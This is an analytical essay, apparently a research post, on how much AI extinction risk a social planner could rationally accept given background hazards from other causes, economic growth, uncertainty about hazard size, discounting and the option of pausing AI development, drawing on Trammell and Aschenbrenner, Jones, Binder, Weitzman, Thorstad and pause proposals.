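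At first people are poor and the planner spends nothing on safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Beyond a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. If γ is above 1, it falls fast enough that the total hazard over all time is finite, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. With log utility (γ = 1), people still gain so much from extra consumption that the hazard falls too slowly, and an eventual catastrophe is certain even under the best policy.

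Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with γ = 1.5, technology growth of 2% a year and a hazard of 0.1% a year today. In this example, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving every human-made danger is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

Their formulas imply that the hazard in this example eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Even in this fairly hopeful model, therefore, the time of perils lasts for centuries, much longer than in Thorstad's most favourable cases.

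### How growth changes the cutoff for AI

If dangerous technology already exists, technological stagnation is dangerous too, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner object to models that treat stagnation as safe. Their objection applies only partly to Jones's model, where the economy still grows at 2% a year without AI. But if the hazard depends on the level of technology, slower growth means spending more years at each dangerous level.

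Suppose again that the background hazard is one in six per century and would last 100 years at 2% growth, but that it now ends when technology reaches a certain level instead of on a certain date. An AI that raises growth to 10% reaches that level in 20 years, which cuts the total background risk from 16.7% to 3.6%. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the planner would accept a 13.6% risk from AI, even though AI doesn't lower the annual hazard at any given level of technology.

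At a discount rate of 2%, the cutoff for this AI is 9.4%. It would be 5.0% if the hazard lasted exactly 100 years regardless of economic growth. A Jones-style calculation that treats the hazard as fixed can therefore understate the tolerable risk by almost half.

The opposite happens if the danger comes from developing new technologies, as when a laboratory creates a new pathogen. This is transition risk, which humanity runs once during a change from one condition to another. If every new technology carries a fixed risk regardless of how quickly it arrives, AI makes humanity face a century's worth of danger in 20 years. Humanity's chance of surviving is the same, but the deaths would come sooner. At r = 2%, the cutoff is about −2%, so the planner should refuse even an AI that carries no immediate risk. Without discounting, the cutoff is slightly below zero.

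Real hazards are probably a mixture of state and transition risks. Nuclear arsenals are mainly a state risk because they threaten humanity every year they exist. Engineered pandemics are partly a transition risk, but knowledge of how to make a pathogen remains dangerous long after its discovery. Someone who expects AI to get humanity through other dangers sooner needs to know which of them further progress will reduce.

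### When faster growth raises the total risk

Faster development can also make each new technology more dangerous, because people have less time to study it before the next one arrives. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the yearly hazard rises in proportion to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years it lasts, so the total hazard is unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard and doubles the total. They note that Jones's model of AI risk assumes ζ is 1.

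Spending on safety can change this. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is less than 1 + β / (γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5. However, the result depends on the kind of safety measure. The model treats all safety spending like a system that monitors wastewater, which can detect outbreaks from any number of laboratories. Its two authors warn that this favours growth, because some measures, such as protective equipment, must be bought separately for each laboratory.

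When both kinds of risk exist, growth can be too slow or too fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the growth rate with the lowest total risk may be limited, but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists (December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026). Up to that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

A small calculation shows how much this rate depends on the background hazard. Suppose that transition risk is 0.1% a year at 2% growth and rises with the square of the growth rate, and that society makes no extra effort to stay safe. Crossing a given range of technology at growth rate g then carries a total risk proportional to

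(state risk + transition risk at g) / g

Total risk is lowest when the yearly state risk equals the yearly transition risk. If the state risk is one in six per century, the safest growth rate is 2.7% a year. Ord's estimate of non-AI risk lowers that rate to 1.7%, and the superforecasters' estimate lowers it to 0.6%. These rates rely on an invented figure for transition risk, but with any such figure, the safest growth rate falls as the state risk falls, because humanity then loses less by moving slowly.

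The safest growth rate can be positive and still be well below the current one, so 2PM, a business newsletter, goes too far when it takes the paper as a general argument against slowing down. If AI raised growth to 10%, that would be far above all three rates in this example.

Growth can also outpace safety measures that develop independently of it, such as treaties. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety improves on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but zero chance if it grows with time to the power of 1.5.

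### Objections to the economic model

Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's one of the best arguments for a time of perils but doubts that consumption causes most of the danger. Engineered pathogens and rogue AI come from new knowledge, which can grow even if consumption does not. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, part of a series by Alex Holness-Tofts and Ben Snodin, answers that knowledge does harm only when somebody uses it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, and they believe the objection does not apply to it.

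Safety research can itself be dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection systems, which could also push an asteroid towards Earth. Ord considers that the greater risk. If many safety technologies were like this, society could not always make itself safer by spending more. Aschenbrenner accepted in 2020 that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research soon diminish.

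The most serious problem is the assumption that society responds well. Preventing extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* also warns that the inverted U may not appear if countries do not coordinate. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft online as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), the researcher Carl Shulman objected that rivalry drives the risk more than the level of consumption does. Rich rivals may spend their extra wealth on weapons instead of safety.

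Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but think the policy would have to be very bad for a long time. They also cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments spend far too little on preventing extinction even if they care only about the near future. If so, that is a reason to put limited weight on the downward half of the curve until governments start to behave as the model predicts.

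### Whether a halt would freeze the danger

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of state risk, a permanent halt to technological growth makes catastrophe certain, because a constant hazard eventually causes one. Very slow growth is not enough to prevent this. With the values in their simulation, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if technology keeps growing faster than the fifth power of time. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is growth that leads to safety".

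How soon that certainty matters depends on the size of the hazard. At the superforecasters' non-AI estimate, a halted society would last 12,500 years on average. For a planner who discounts at 2% a year, a permanent hazard of that size reduces the future's value by only about 0.4%. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion, asks whether humanity might still be well before the peak of the curve. If today's danger is low and the peak is high, stopping could be the better choice for anyone who cares little about the very distant future.

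The hazard could also fall during a halt in technology, because countries could still sign treaties, dismantle weapons and get better at using existing safety measures. For a hazard that starts at one in six per century, the total chance of extinction over all future time would be one in six if the hazard fell by 1% a year, and under 9% if it fell by 2% a year.

The hazard could also rise during a halt. Existing knowledge of how to make weapons would keep spreading, and countries with stagnant economies might fight over what they have. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes the choice between stasis and progress as one between two sets of risks, with neither option safe by default.

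If only AI development halts, medicine and other safety technologies could keep improving. In that case, the danger from other causes might fall almost as quickly without AI, and the planner would have little reason to accept a large AI risk to escape it. Within AI development, Gan separates the danger of operating existing models from the danger of building stronger ones. A pause stops only the second, but safety research during the pause can make later models less dangerous.

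## When the size of the hazard is unknown

Estimates of the background hazard differ by a factor of about 1,600, and nobody knows which is right. The calculations so far each treat one estimate as known. Averaging the estimates and putting the result into the cutoff formula can overstate the tolerable AI risk about 400-fold for a planner who does not discount the future.

### Why the average hazard gives the wrong answer

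Suppose a planner thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest fossil-record level, or one in six per century. The average is 0.091% a year, and at that rate humanity would last about 1,100 years on average. If γ is 2, r is zero, and successful AI brings infinite consumption but leaves the hazard unchanged, the formula gives a cutoff of 0.62% for that average hazard.

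But this planner should expect humanity to last about 435,000 years, not 1,100, because the world is equally likely to be safe, in which case humanity lasts 870,000 years on average, or dangerous, in which case it lasts 550. Infinite consumption is worth about 6.8 years of life at the utility ceiling, so the planner should accept an AI risk of at most 6.8 in 435,000, or 16 in a million.

Averaging the two separate cutoffs, 8 in a million and 1.2%, doesn't work either, because it gives 0.6%. Welfare at the ceiling is proportional to 1/(r + h), so the planner has to average that quantity instead of h. If p is the planner's credence in a hazard, meaning the probability they assign to it, the right cutoff is a weighted average of the separate cutoffs, in which each hazard has the weight

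[p / (r + h)] / [sum of p / (r + h) over all the hazards]

If we consider the two worlds equally likely and don't discount future years, the safe world gets 99.94% of the weight, because extinction there would eliminate about 1,600 times as many years.

Even a small credence in the safe world lowers the cutoff sharply. A planner who is certain of the dangerous world has a cutoff of 1.2%. With 1% credence in the safe world, the expected future rises from 550 years to about 9,200 and the cutoff falls to 0.07%. The safe world stops making much difference only when that credence is well below 1 in 1,600.

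The result also holds when intermediate hazard levels are included. Equal credence in all seven levels, from the lowest fossil ceiling to one in six per century, gives a cutoff of about 50 in a million, and the lowest level accounts for 88% of the expected future. The pattern is similar near log utility, where γ = 1.01 gives cutoffs of 0.5% and 85% for the two extreme hazards, but 0.6% for a planner unsure which is correct.

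A planner who gives credence to the lowest hazard level from the fossil record is making a strong assumption, because they must also believe that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and all future inventions add almost nothing to the natural dangers.

### When AI would remove the danger

Now suppose that successful AI lowers the hazard to the fossil-record level in either world. This changes nothing in the safe world, but in the dangerous one it raises humanity's expected survival from 550 years to 870,000. A planner who declines AI gets the long future only if the world is already safe, which has a probability of 50%. Adopting AI secures that future unless AI kills everyone, so the cutoff for tolerable AI risk is almost exactly 50%.

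In general, the cutoff is roughly the credence placed on the dangerous world, so it would be about 10% for someone who gave that world a one in ten chance. These figures assume that the danger would be permanent without AI. If it would end by itself after a century, AI would prevent only a one in six chance of extinction in the dangerous world, and the cutoff with equal credences would fall from 50% to 8.3%.

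The table compares the two methods for a planner with equal credence in both worlds.

| Discount rate (r) | Hazard unchanged by AI: using the average hazard | Hazard unchanged by AI: averaging welfare | Hazard lowered by AI: using the average hazard | Hazard lowered by AI: averaging welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62% | 0.0016% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.69% | 0.13% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.25% | 0.97% | 48% | 33% |
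| 2% | 7.30% | 7.29% | 11.3% | 11.2% |

In every row, using the average hazard makes the planner too willing to gamble. But discounting at Jones's rate of 2% makes the two worlds almost equally valuable, so the error is too small to matter.

### Weitzman's argument about uncertain discount rates

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same effect in a different problem. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) examines how to value the distant consequences of projects such as limiting climate change when nobody knows what interest rates will be centuries from now.

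Weitzman's rule is to calculate the discount factor in each scenario, average the factors, and then work out the rate that the average implies. At a constant rate, the discount factor is e^(−rate × years), so the factors in high-rate scenarios shrink fastest and soon add almost nothing to the average. The implied rate therefore starts at the average of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest one as the number of years grows.

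For a background hazard, the discount factor is the probability that humanity is still alive. If the two worlds get equal credence, the implied hazard starts at 0.091% a year and falls to 0.025% after 1,000 years and 0.00014% after 5,000. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is 49%, and almost all of that comes from the safe world. With a constant hazard of 0.091% a year, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000.

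The philosopher Christian Tarsney explains this decline in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The longer humanity survives, the stronger the evidence that the hazard was low all along. After 1,000 years of survival, credence in the dangerous world should fall from 50% to 14%. The hazard itself does not change, but the planner can already anticipate what survival would show.

Weitzman simply assumes that discount factors are the right thing to average. This is open to question for interest rates but much harder to dispute for a hazard, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possible hazard.

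A narrower disagreement than the one between the fossil-based estimate and one in six also produces this effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* applies it to the Stern Review's hazard of 0.1% a year and Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the true figure is at least ten times lower. At Stern's figure, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. Equal credence in 0.1% and 0.01% raises that chance to 18%. The cutoff for the planner with γ = 2 and no discounting is then 0.13%, compared with 0.38% if the planner uses the average hazard.

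Britain and France have acted on Weitzman's argument by adopting, for public projects, discount rates that decline over time. Freeman, Groom and Pizer describe the argument as the basis for such rates.

### Hazards close to zero and uncertain values

Some probability distributions over the hazard make the expected length of the future infinite. Suppose a planner thinks the yearly hazard h is equally likely to take any value between zero and the yearly equivalent of one in six per century. Hazards close to zero then contribute so much to the average of 1/h that it is infinite, so the cutoff for tolerable AI risk is zero.

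A limit on how long humanity can last makes this result less extreme. Tarsney notes that the brightening Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in about 500 million years. If humanity cannot last beyond then, this planner's expected future is only about 7,800 years and the cutoff is 0.09%. That is about a seventh of the 0.62% that the average hazard gives, but well above zero.

Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* similarly finds that the expected harm from climate change approaches infinity if there is even an infinitesimal probability that the right rate of time preference is close to zero. The same reasoning would apply to a planner who is unsure how much to discount. At the lowest fossil hazard, equal credence in r = 2% and r = 0 gives a cutoff of 12 in a million, compared with 7.1% for r = 2% alone.

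Averaging over discount rates is more doubtful than averaging over hazards, though, because time preference is partly a moral judgement, while the hazard is a fact about the world. Averaging moral views requires a common scale for welfare, and the views that value the distant future most will dominate on almost any scale. Tarsney points out that philosophers disagree about whether to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

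### If the hazard changes over time

The calculation assumes the hazard is unknown but constant. A planner in the safe world must stay there for hundreds of thousands of years to get the full benefit.

*Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, makes the corresponding point about interest rates. Uncertainty lowers the long-run rate when rates are persistent, meaning that a low rate now makes a low rate later more likely. Weitzman accepts that the result eventually stops holding if rates always drift back to a known average.

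Suppose the hazard were redrawn every century, with equal chances of being at the fossil-record level or one in six. No world would stay safe for long, and the cutoff would be 0.6%, almost the same as the cutoff for the average hazard. If the safe world instead stayed safe for 10,000 years and then became as dangerous as the dangerous one, the cutoff would be 0.12%.

The lowest cutoffs therefore depend on the hazard persisting over periods for which nobody has evidence about human-made dangers. Ten thousand years is about twice as long as people have had writing. But if the hazard persists for only that long, the tolerable risk still falls to a fifth of what the average hazard implies.

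### When a fragile world is dangerous on both counts

So far we have assumed that the AI risk is the same in both worlds, but it may well be higher in the dangerous one. Rivalry between countries, careless laboratories and weak international agreements would make both an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe more likely. Published estimates fit this pattern. Superforecasters give low figures for extinction from AI and from other causes, while Ord gives high figures for both.

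If AI is riskier in the worlds where humanity has less to lose, the expected loss from adopting it is smaller than the average AI risk implies. Weitzman excludes this kind of link by assuming that a project's payoff is independent of which scenario turns out to be true. To include it, the planner should average the AI risk over the possible worlds using the same weights as for the cutoff.

Suppose the two worlds are again equally likely, with r = 0 and a hazard that AI does not change. If AI were perfectly safe in the safe world, the planner would accept an AI extinction risk of up to 2.5% in the dangerous one. The average AI risk across the two worlds would then be about 1.2%, nearly 800 times the 16 in a million that the planner would accept if the risks were unrelated.

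That is an extreme case. If AI were ten times as risky in the dangerous world as in the safe one, the highest tolerable average risk would be only 86 in a million. The safe world still has almost all the weight, so the risk there must stay below about 16 in a million.

Real estimates give a less extreme result. Suppose a planner gives equal credence to the superforecasters' figures (0.38% for AI and 0.8% per century for other causes) and to Ord's (10% and 7%). The simple average of the AI risks is 5.2%. Without discounting, the weighted average is only 1.3%, because the superforecasters' figures imply an expected future about nine times as long. This is still above the cutoff of 0.10%, so the planner declines to adopt AI. At a discount rate of 2%, the weighted average is 5.1%, which is below the cutoff of 7.2%, so the planner adopts it.

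If successful AI would make both worlds equally safe, a link between AI risk and the risk from other causes no longer matters. Survivors have the same long future in either world, so only the average AI risk counts, and the cutoff for tolerable AI risk stays at 50%. The cutoff does depend on whether AI could make a fragile world safe, and the problems that make it fragile might also stop people from using AI well. If AI had only a one in ten chance of removing the danger in the fragile world, the cutoff would fall to 9%.

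Other links could have the opposite effect. Tarsney thinks it natural that favourable assumptions about the distant future tend to go together. If a safe world is also likely to have more people or better lives, it deserves even more weight, and the planner should accept less risk when AI leaves the hazard unchanged.

### Whether a small chance of a long future should decide

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, like Thorstad's other critics, argues that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes can determine what a planner should do. A planner who is 99% sure that humanity faces a one in six chance of extinction every century may find it odd to base the decision on the remaining 1%.

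Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that people often assign the 1% without arguing for it. Countless claims about the distant future are possible, and since most of them exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. He would give a probability below 10^(−100) to an invented "time of carols", in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever. He sees no obvious reason to give even 1 in 10^15 to a claim that risk is high now, will soon fall at least 10,000-fold and will then stay low for a million years or more.

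Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had used the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols are far less credible than a future in which humanity becomes safe. *Extinction risk and longtermism* goes further, suggesting a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, though its author admits that this is a subjective judgement.

Thorstad is right that a credence needs support, but 1% credence in a low hazard is easier to support than the claims he criticizes. The hazard doesn't have to fall if human-made dangers are already very unlikely to kill everyone, and some specialists doubt that nuclear war or pandemics could cause extinction. The assumption that the hazard stays low for so long is again the weak point.

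The objection is stronger when the possible futures are longer. With the two hazards used here, the safe future is only 1,600 times as long as the dangerous one, so a one-in-a-million credence in it has almost no effect. But Tarsney also considers futures that last until the stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. A one-in-a-million credence in a future that long would add 100 million years to the expected total and lower the cutoff to about 7 in 100 million.

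One response is to ignore very small probabilities. Tarsney suggests removing the best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability, and checking whether the decision changes. Thorstad lists thresholds that others have proposed, from about 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet) down to 5 in 10^16 (the philosopher Bradley Monton). A 1% credence is far above all of these thresholds. But a planner who used Condorcet's would also ignore an AI risk of 8 in a million, so the strictest cutoffs for tolerable AI risk would not affect that planner's decision.

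Small credences can also make the planner accept a high risk from AI. If the planner is certain that the world is dangerous but gives a 1% chance that successful AI would permanently lower the hazard to the fossil-record level, the cutoff is 94%. If the planner instead gives a 1% chance that the world is already safe, and no chance that AI would make it safer, the cutoff is 0.07%. With both 1% chances, the cutoff is 48%.

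Thorstad compares this kind of argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God for the chance of an infinite reward. The traditional objection is that some other god might punish believers, so the choice depends on which god is more likely. Similarly, the choice for a planner who does not discount depends on whether humanity is more likely to be safe already or to become safe only through AI. If the planner gives the first a 1% chance and the second a 0.1% chance, the cutoff is about 9%.

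## When AI can be delayed

A society that finds AI too dangerous today could adopt it later, but the cutoffs so far assume that the planner must either adopt AI now or give it up for ever. If waiting makes AI safer, the planner must weigh that gain against the risk of extinction from other causes during each extra year of waiting.

Delaying AI increases exposure to the background hazard, which is a state risk, in the hope of reducing the transition risk of launching AI. The distinction comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses "step risk" for what Ord calls "transition risk" in *The Precipice*.

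### The highest launch risk worth taking

Damon Binder turned this trade-off into a very small model in 2021. The planner has one aim, which is that humanity survives until the launch and then survives the launch itself. A successful AI removes every other danger for good, and a failed one kills everybody. Until the launch, humanity faces the background hazard h, while safety research lowers the AI risk at a yearly rate λ. If a launch today would carry a risk of δ₀, the chance of success with a launch in year t is

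e^(−ht) × (1 − δ₀e^(−λt))

Suppose the AI risk has fallen to δ. Waiting another year lowers it by about λδ. The cost is h × (1 − δ), because dying from another cause makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. The planner should launch when the two are equal:

λδ = h(1 − δ), which gives δ* = h / (h + λ)

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, states the same rule in terms of safety: launch once the chance of a safe launch is growing, in proportion, no faster than the background hazard. Binder's own example has a hazard of 0.1% a year and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year, which gives a threshold of 1%. Here are the thresholds for other values:

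| Background hazard per century | AI risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (fossil ceiling, genus *Homo*) | 0.011% | 0.0011% | 0.0001% |
| 0.8% (superforecasters) | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| 4% (domain experts) | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 7% (Ord, without AI) | 7.0% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| 17% (one in six) | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

(A rate of 100% a year is continuous, so the risk falls by 63% in the first year rather than to zero.)

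The now-or-never planner accepted a 99.9% risk from an AI that would end a permanent hazard of one in six per century. If the planner can wait and λ is 10%, the same hazard justifies a risk of only 1.8%. The now-or-never planner accepted so much risk because giving up AI forever meant certain extinction eventually, and almost any gamble is better than that. A planner who can wait a year faces a 0.18% chance of extinction in that time, followed by a safer launch.

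If a launch today carried a 50% risk, for example, this planner would wait 33 years. Humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving the wait and a 98% chance of surviving the launch, or 92% overall. The cutoff returns to near 100% only if λ is zero, because waiting then gains nothing.

The rule can mislead if safety progress is uneven, because it compares launching now only with a short delay. Suppose the AI risk is 10%, the hazard is one in six per century and λ is 1%, so under the rule humanity should launch now. If researchers will make a breakthrough in five years that raises λ to 100% for a year, waiting six years gives humanity a 95% chance of survival, compared with 90% from launching now.

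Uncertainty about the hazard is easier to handle here than it was for the now-or-never planner. Over a wait of a few decades, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on the average hazard, and a successful AI leads to the same long future whatever the hazard was. A planner who gives equal credence to the lowest fossil hazard and to one in six a century can therefore use the average, 0.091% a year, which gives a threshold of 0.9% when λ is 10%.

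### What an impatient planner loses by waiting

Time preference adds a second cost of waiting, because it makes a later success worth less. If life before AI were worth nothing compared with life after it, the threshold would become

δ* = (r + h) / (r + h + λ)

At r = 2% and λ = 10%, this is 16.7% with no background hazard and 17.9% with a hazard of one in six. The hazard makes little difference because the planner is so eager for the benefits.

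But in Jones's model with γ = 2, life before AI is worth a great deal, since infinite wealth raises the utility of a year only from 6 to 7. Let q be the welfare of a year before AI as a share of the welfare of a year after it, which is 6/7 here. If successful AI multiplies the hazard by φ, the threshold is

δ* = [r + h − q(r + φh)] / (r + h + λ)

The next table uses r = 2% and λ = 10%.

| Background hazard per century | Life before AI counts for nothing | q = 6/7, AI removes the hazard | q = 6/7, AI leaves it unchanged |
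|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.8% | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 7% | 17.2% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 17% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Counting life before AI makes the planner much more patient. A year of delay now makes that year one-seventh worse than it could have been, instead of wasting it entirely, so the loss is only 0.29% of the value of the future after AI. A hazard of 0.18% a year is large relative to that loss, and the hazard now raises the threshold by more than half if AI would remove it. If AI would leave the hazard unchanged, launching sooner brings no extra safety, so the hazard again has almost no effect on the threshold.

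Ordinary growth further reduces the loss from waiting. As people get richer without AI, q approaches 1, and the 3.8% threshold falls to 2.4% after 50 years. If an AI would carry a 20% risk today and would remove a hazard of one in six, the now-or-never planner, whose cutoff is 15.2%, never launches it. A planner who can wait launches it after 19 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.1%. Without any background hazard, that planner would wait 27 years, until the risk was 1.4%.

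The opposite happens when the risk is 10%. A planner who must choose now or never accepts the risk immediately, while a planner who can delay waits 11 years before accepting it.

### Governments that fear for themselves

Binder points out that most decision-makers care more about the survival of themselves, their country or their ideals than about humanity's. A government that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher hazard than the species does, since most wars that could destroy a country would leave people alive elsewhere. If it puts its own risk of destruction at 1% a year and λ is 10%, it will launch AI once the AI risk falls to 9%. At Binder's hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the risk falls to 1%.

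Binder concludes that publishing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. This applies only if, without the technique, something such as a treaty would have stopped the government before it launched. Suppose the technique cuts the AI risk from 12% to 6%, so the government launches immediately, although humanity would do better to wait. Without the technique, the same government in Binder's model would have launched about three years later at a risk of 9%, which is worse.

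### Pauses in Jones's model

Houlden also added pauses to the model in which the planner chooses how long to run the AI, again assuming 2% yearly growth whenever the AI is off.

In one test, Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly extinction risk, and a six-month pause that lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause always makes the planner willing to run the AI for longer afterwards, but it also delays the growth. In these results, the pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, the value of the future rises by 3.27%, while in some other cases it falls by around 0.4%.

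Houlden then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the AI risk falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In the original results, a long pause was best in some cases, including one of 13 years that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%, but no pause was best when curvature was high. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code. The code had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall, and the corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

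The correction matters because Jones prefers high curvature. Recalculating the model with γ = 2, a 2% discount rate and an AI risk that falls by 10% a year gives a best pause of about 14 years. After the pause, the planner runs the AI for 6 years at a yearly risk of 0.25%, instead of for 2.4 years at 1%. Even a six-month pause that cuts the risk by 5% raises welfare by 0.07%, so the original conclusion against short pauses at high curvature is also doubtful.

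If there is also a one-in-six chance per century of extinction from other causes, and AI does not change that chance, the best pause shortens from about 14 years to 13.

### How fast AI risk must fall

All these results assume that AI gets safer while people wait. Rearranging Binder's rule gives the slowest rate of improvement that makes waiting worthwhile:

λ = h(1 − δ) / δ

We can apply this to each group's estimates of the two risks, treating its figure for AI as the risk of a launch today. The rate is 0.7% a year for Ord, 1.3% for the tournament's domain experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. These rates are surprisingly close, given how much the groups disagree about the size of the danger. People who think other causes of extinction are likely also tend to think AI is dangerous, so they expect waiting to add more risk from other causes but also to remove more risk from AI.

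This agreement no longer holds once the planner has a time preference. With r = 2%, γ = 2 and an AI that removes the hazard, the rate is 1.5% a year on Ord's figures but about 75% on the superforecasters'. An impatient planner who thinks AI carries only a 0.38% risk loses more by postponing great wealth than any likely gain in safety would make up for.

It is unclear whether AI risk would fall by even 2% a year. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, and instead works backwards from an example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In that example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict limits on each company's risk reduce this to about 40%. Gan treats the limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause. For the pause to reduce risk by the same amount, each month of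 safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which makes λ about 100% a year.

That rate is far above 2%, but it is not evidence that pauses work. The forecasters chose their numbers "for the sake of example", and the conversion to a pause is Gan's assumption. The example also concerns loss of control, which people might survive.

Even at that rate, a short pause would not be enough. With a background hazard of one in six, the planner should wait until the AI risk falls below 0.18%, which would take about six and a half years from a starting risk of 75%.

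Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a reply from the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. The two may not disagree much about λ. A fall in risk from 75% to 40%, for example, would be a great reduction but would still leave the risk at hundreds of times the threshold.

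### What people do with the time

Houlden warns that a pause is unlikely to help without investment in safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would link any slowdown to a shift of resources. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, companies would have an incentive to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI or making further research safer.

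In Gan's model, a pause halves the speed of safety learning if companies use all their computing power to serve customers, but more than doubles it if they move the freed research capacity into safety work. The most ambitious policy puts all computing power into safety for a year. Development then follows its original path a year late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, the company needs a smaller share of it for development and can give the rest to safety. This policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if research is only 69% as productive as Gan's fitted value. But these figures come from the same invented example, and Gan assumes that companies obey the rules.

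The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late than early, because more capable models can then help with safety research and mistakes are more dangerous. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the system they plan to launch. In his scenario, very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months, fairly fast progress continues for about a year, and after several more years progress becomes very slow.

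Binder's rule then favours waiting to launch until the burst is over and progress has slowed. At a hazard of one in six, the threshold rises from 0.18% to 15% as λ falls from 100% to 1%. For someone who expects a burst once the system exists, slow progress so far is not enough reason to launch before the burst.

### The price of actual proposals

The delays companies have adopted are short. In November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

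Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock tested this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because companies continue their research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

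At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table gives the chance that another cause would end humanity during each delay.

| Background hazard per century | Six weeks | Four months (126 days) | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00001% | 0.00004% | 0.001% |
| 0.8% | 0.001% | 0.003% | 0.08% |
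| 7% | 0.009% | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| 17% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.8% |

For a planner who cares only about survival, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by about 1.8 percentage points, even at the highest hazard. If the AI risk starts at 10% or more, only modest safety progress is needed to justify the delay. If it starts at 0.38%, the delay cannot be justified at that hazard, because the risk cannot fall by 1.8 points.

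The true risk of delay could be higher, because existing AI systems remain in use during a pause. In Gan's scenario, the AI available at the start of the pause carries a hazard of about 0.23% a month, or 2.8% a year. That is 15 times a background hazard of one in six per century. If Gan's figure were even roughly right, most of the danger in waiting would come from AI that people already have, not from nuclear weapons or pandemics. Safety research would reduce the hazard from AI during the pause, but that hazard would start much higher if the pause began later, with more capable systems in use.

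A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that capabilities would leap ahead when the pause ended. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when it was needed.

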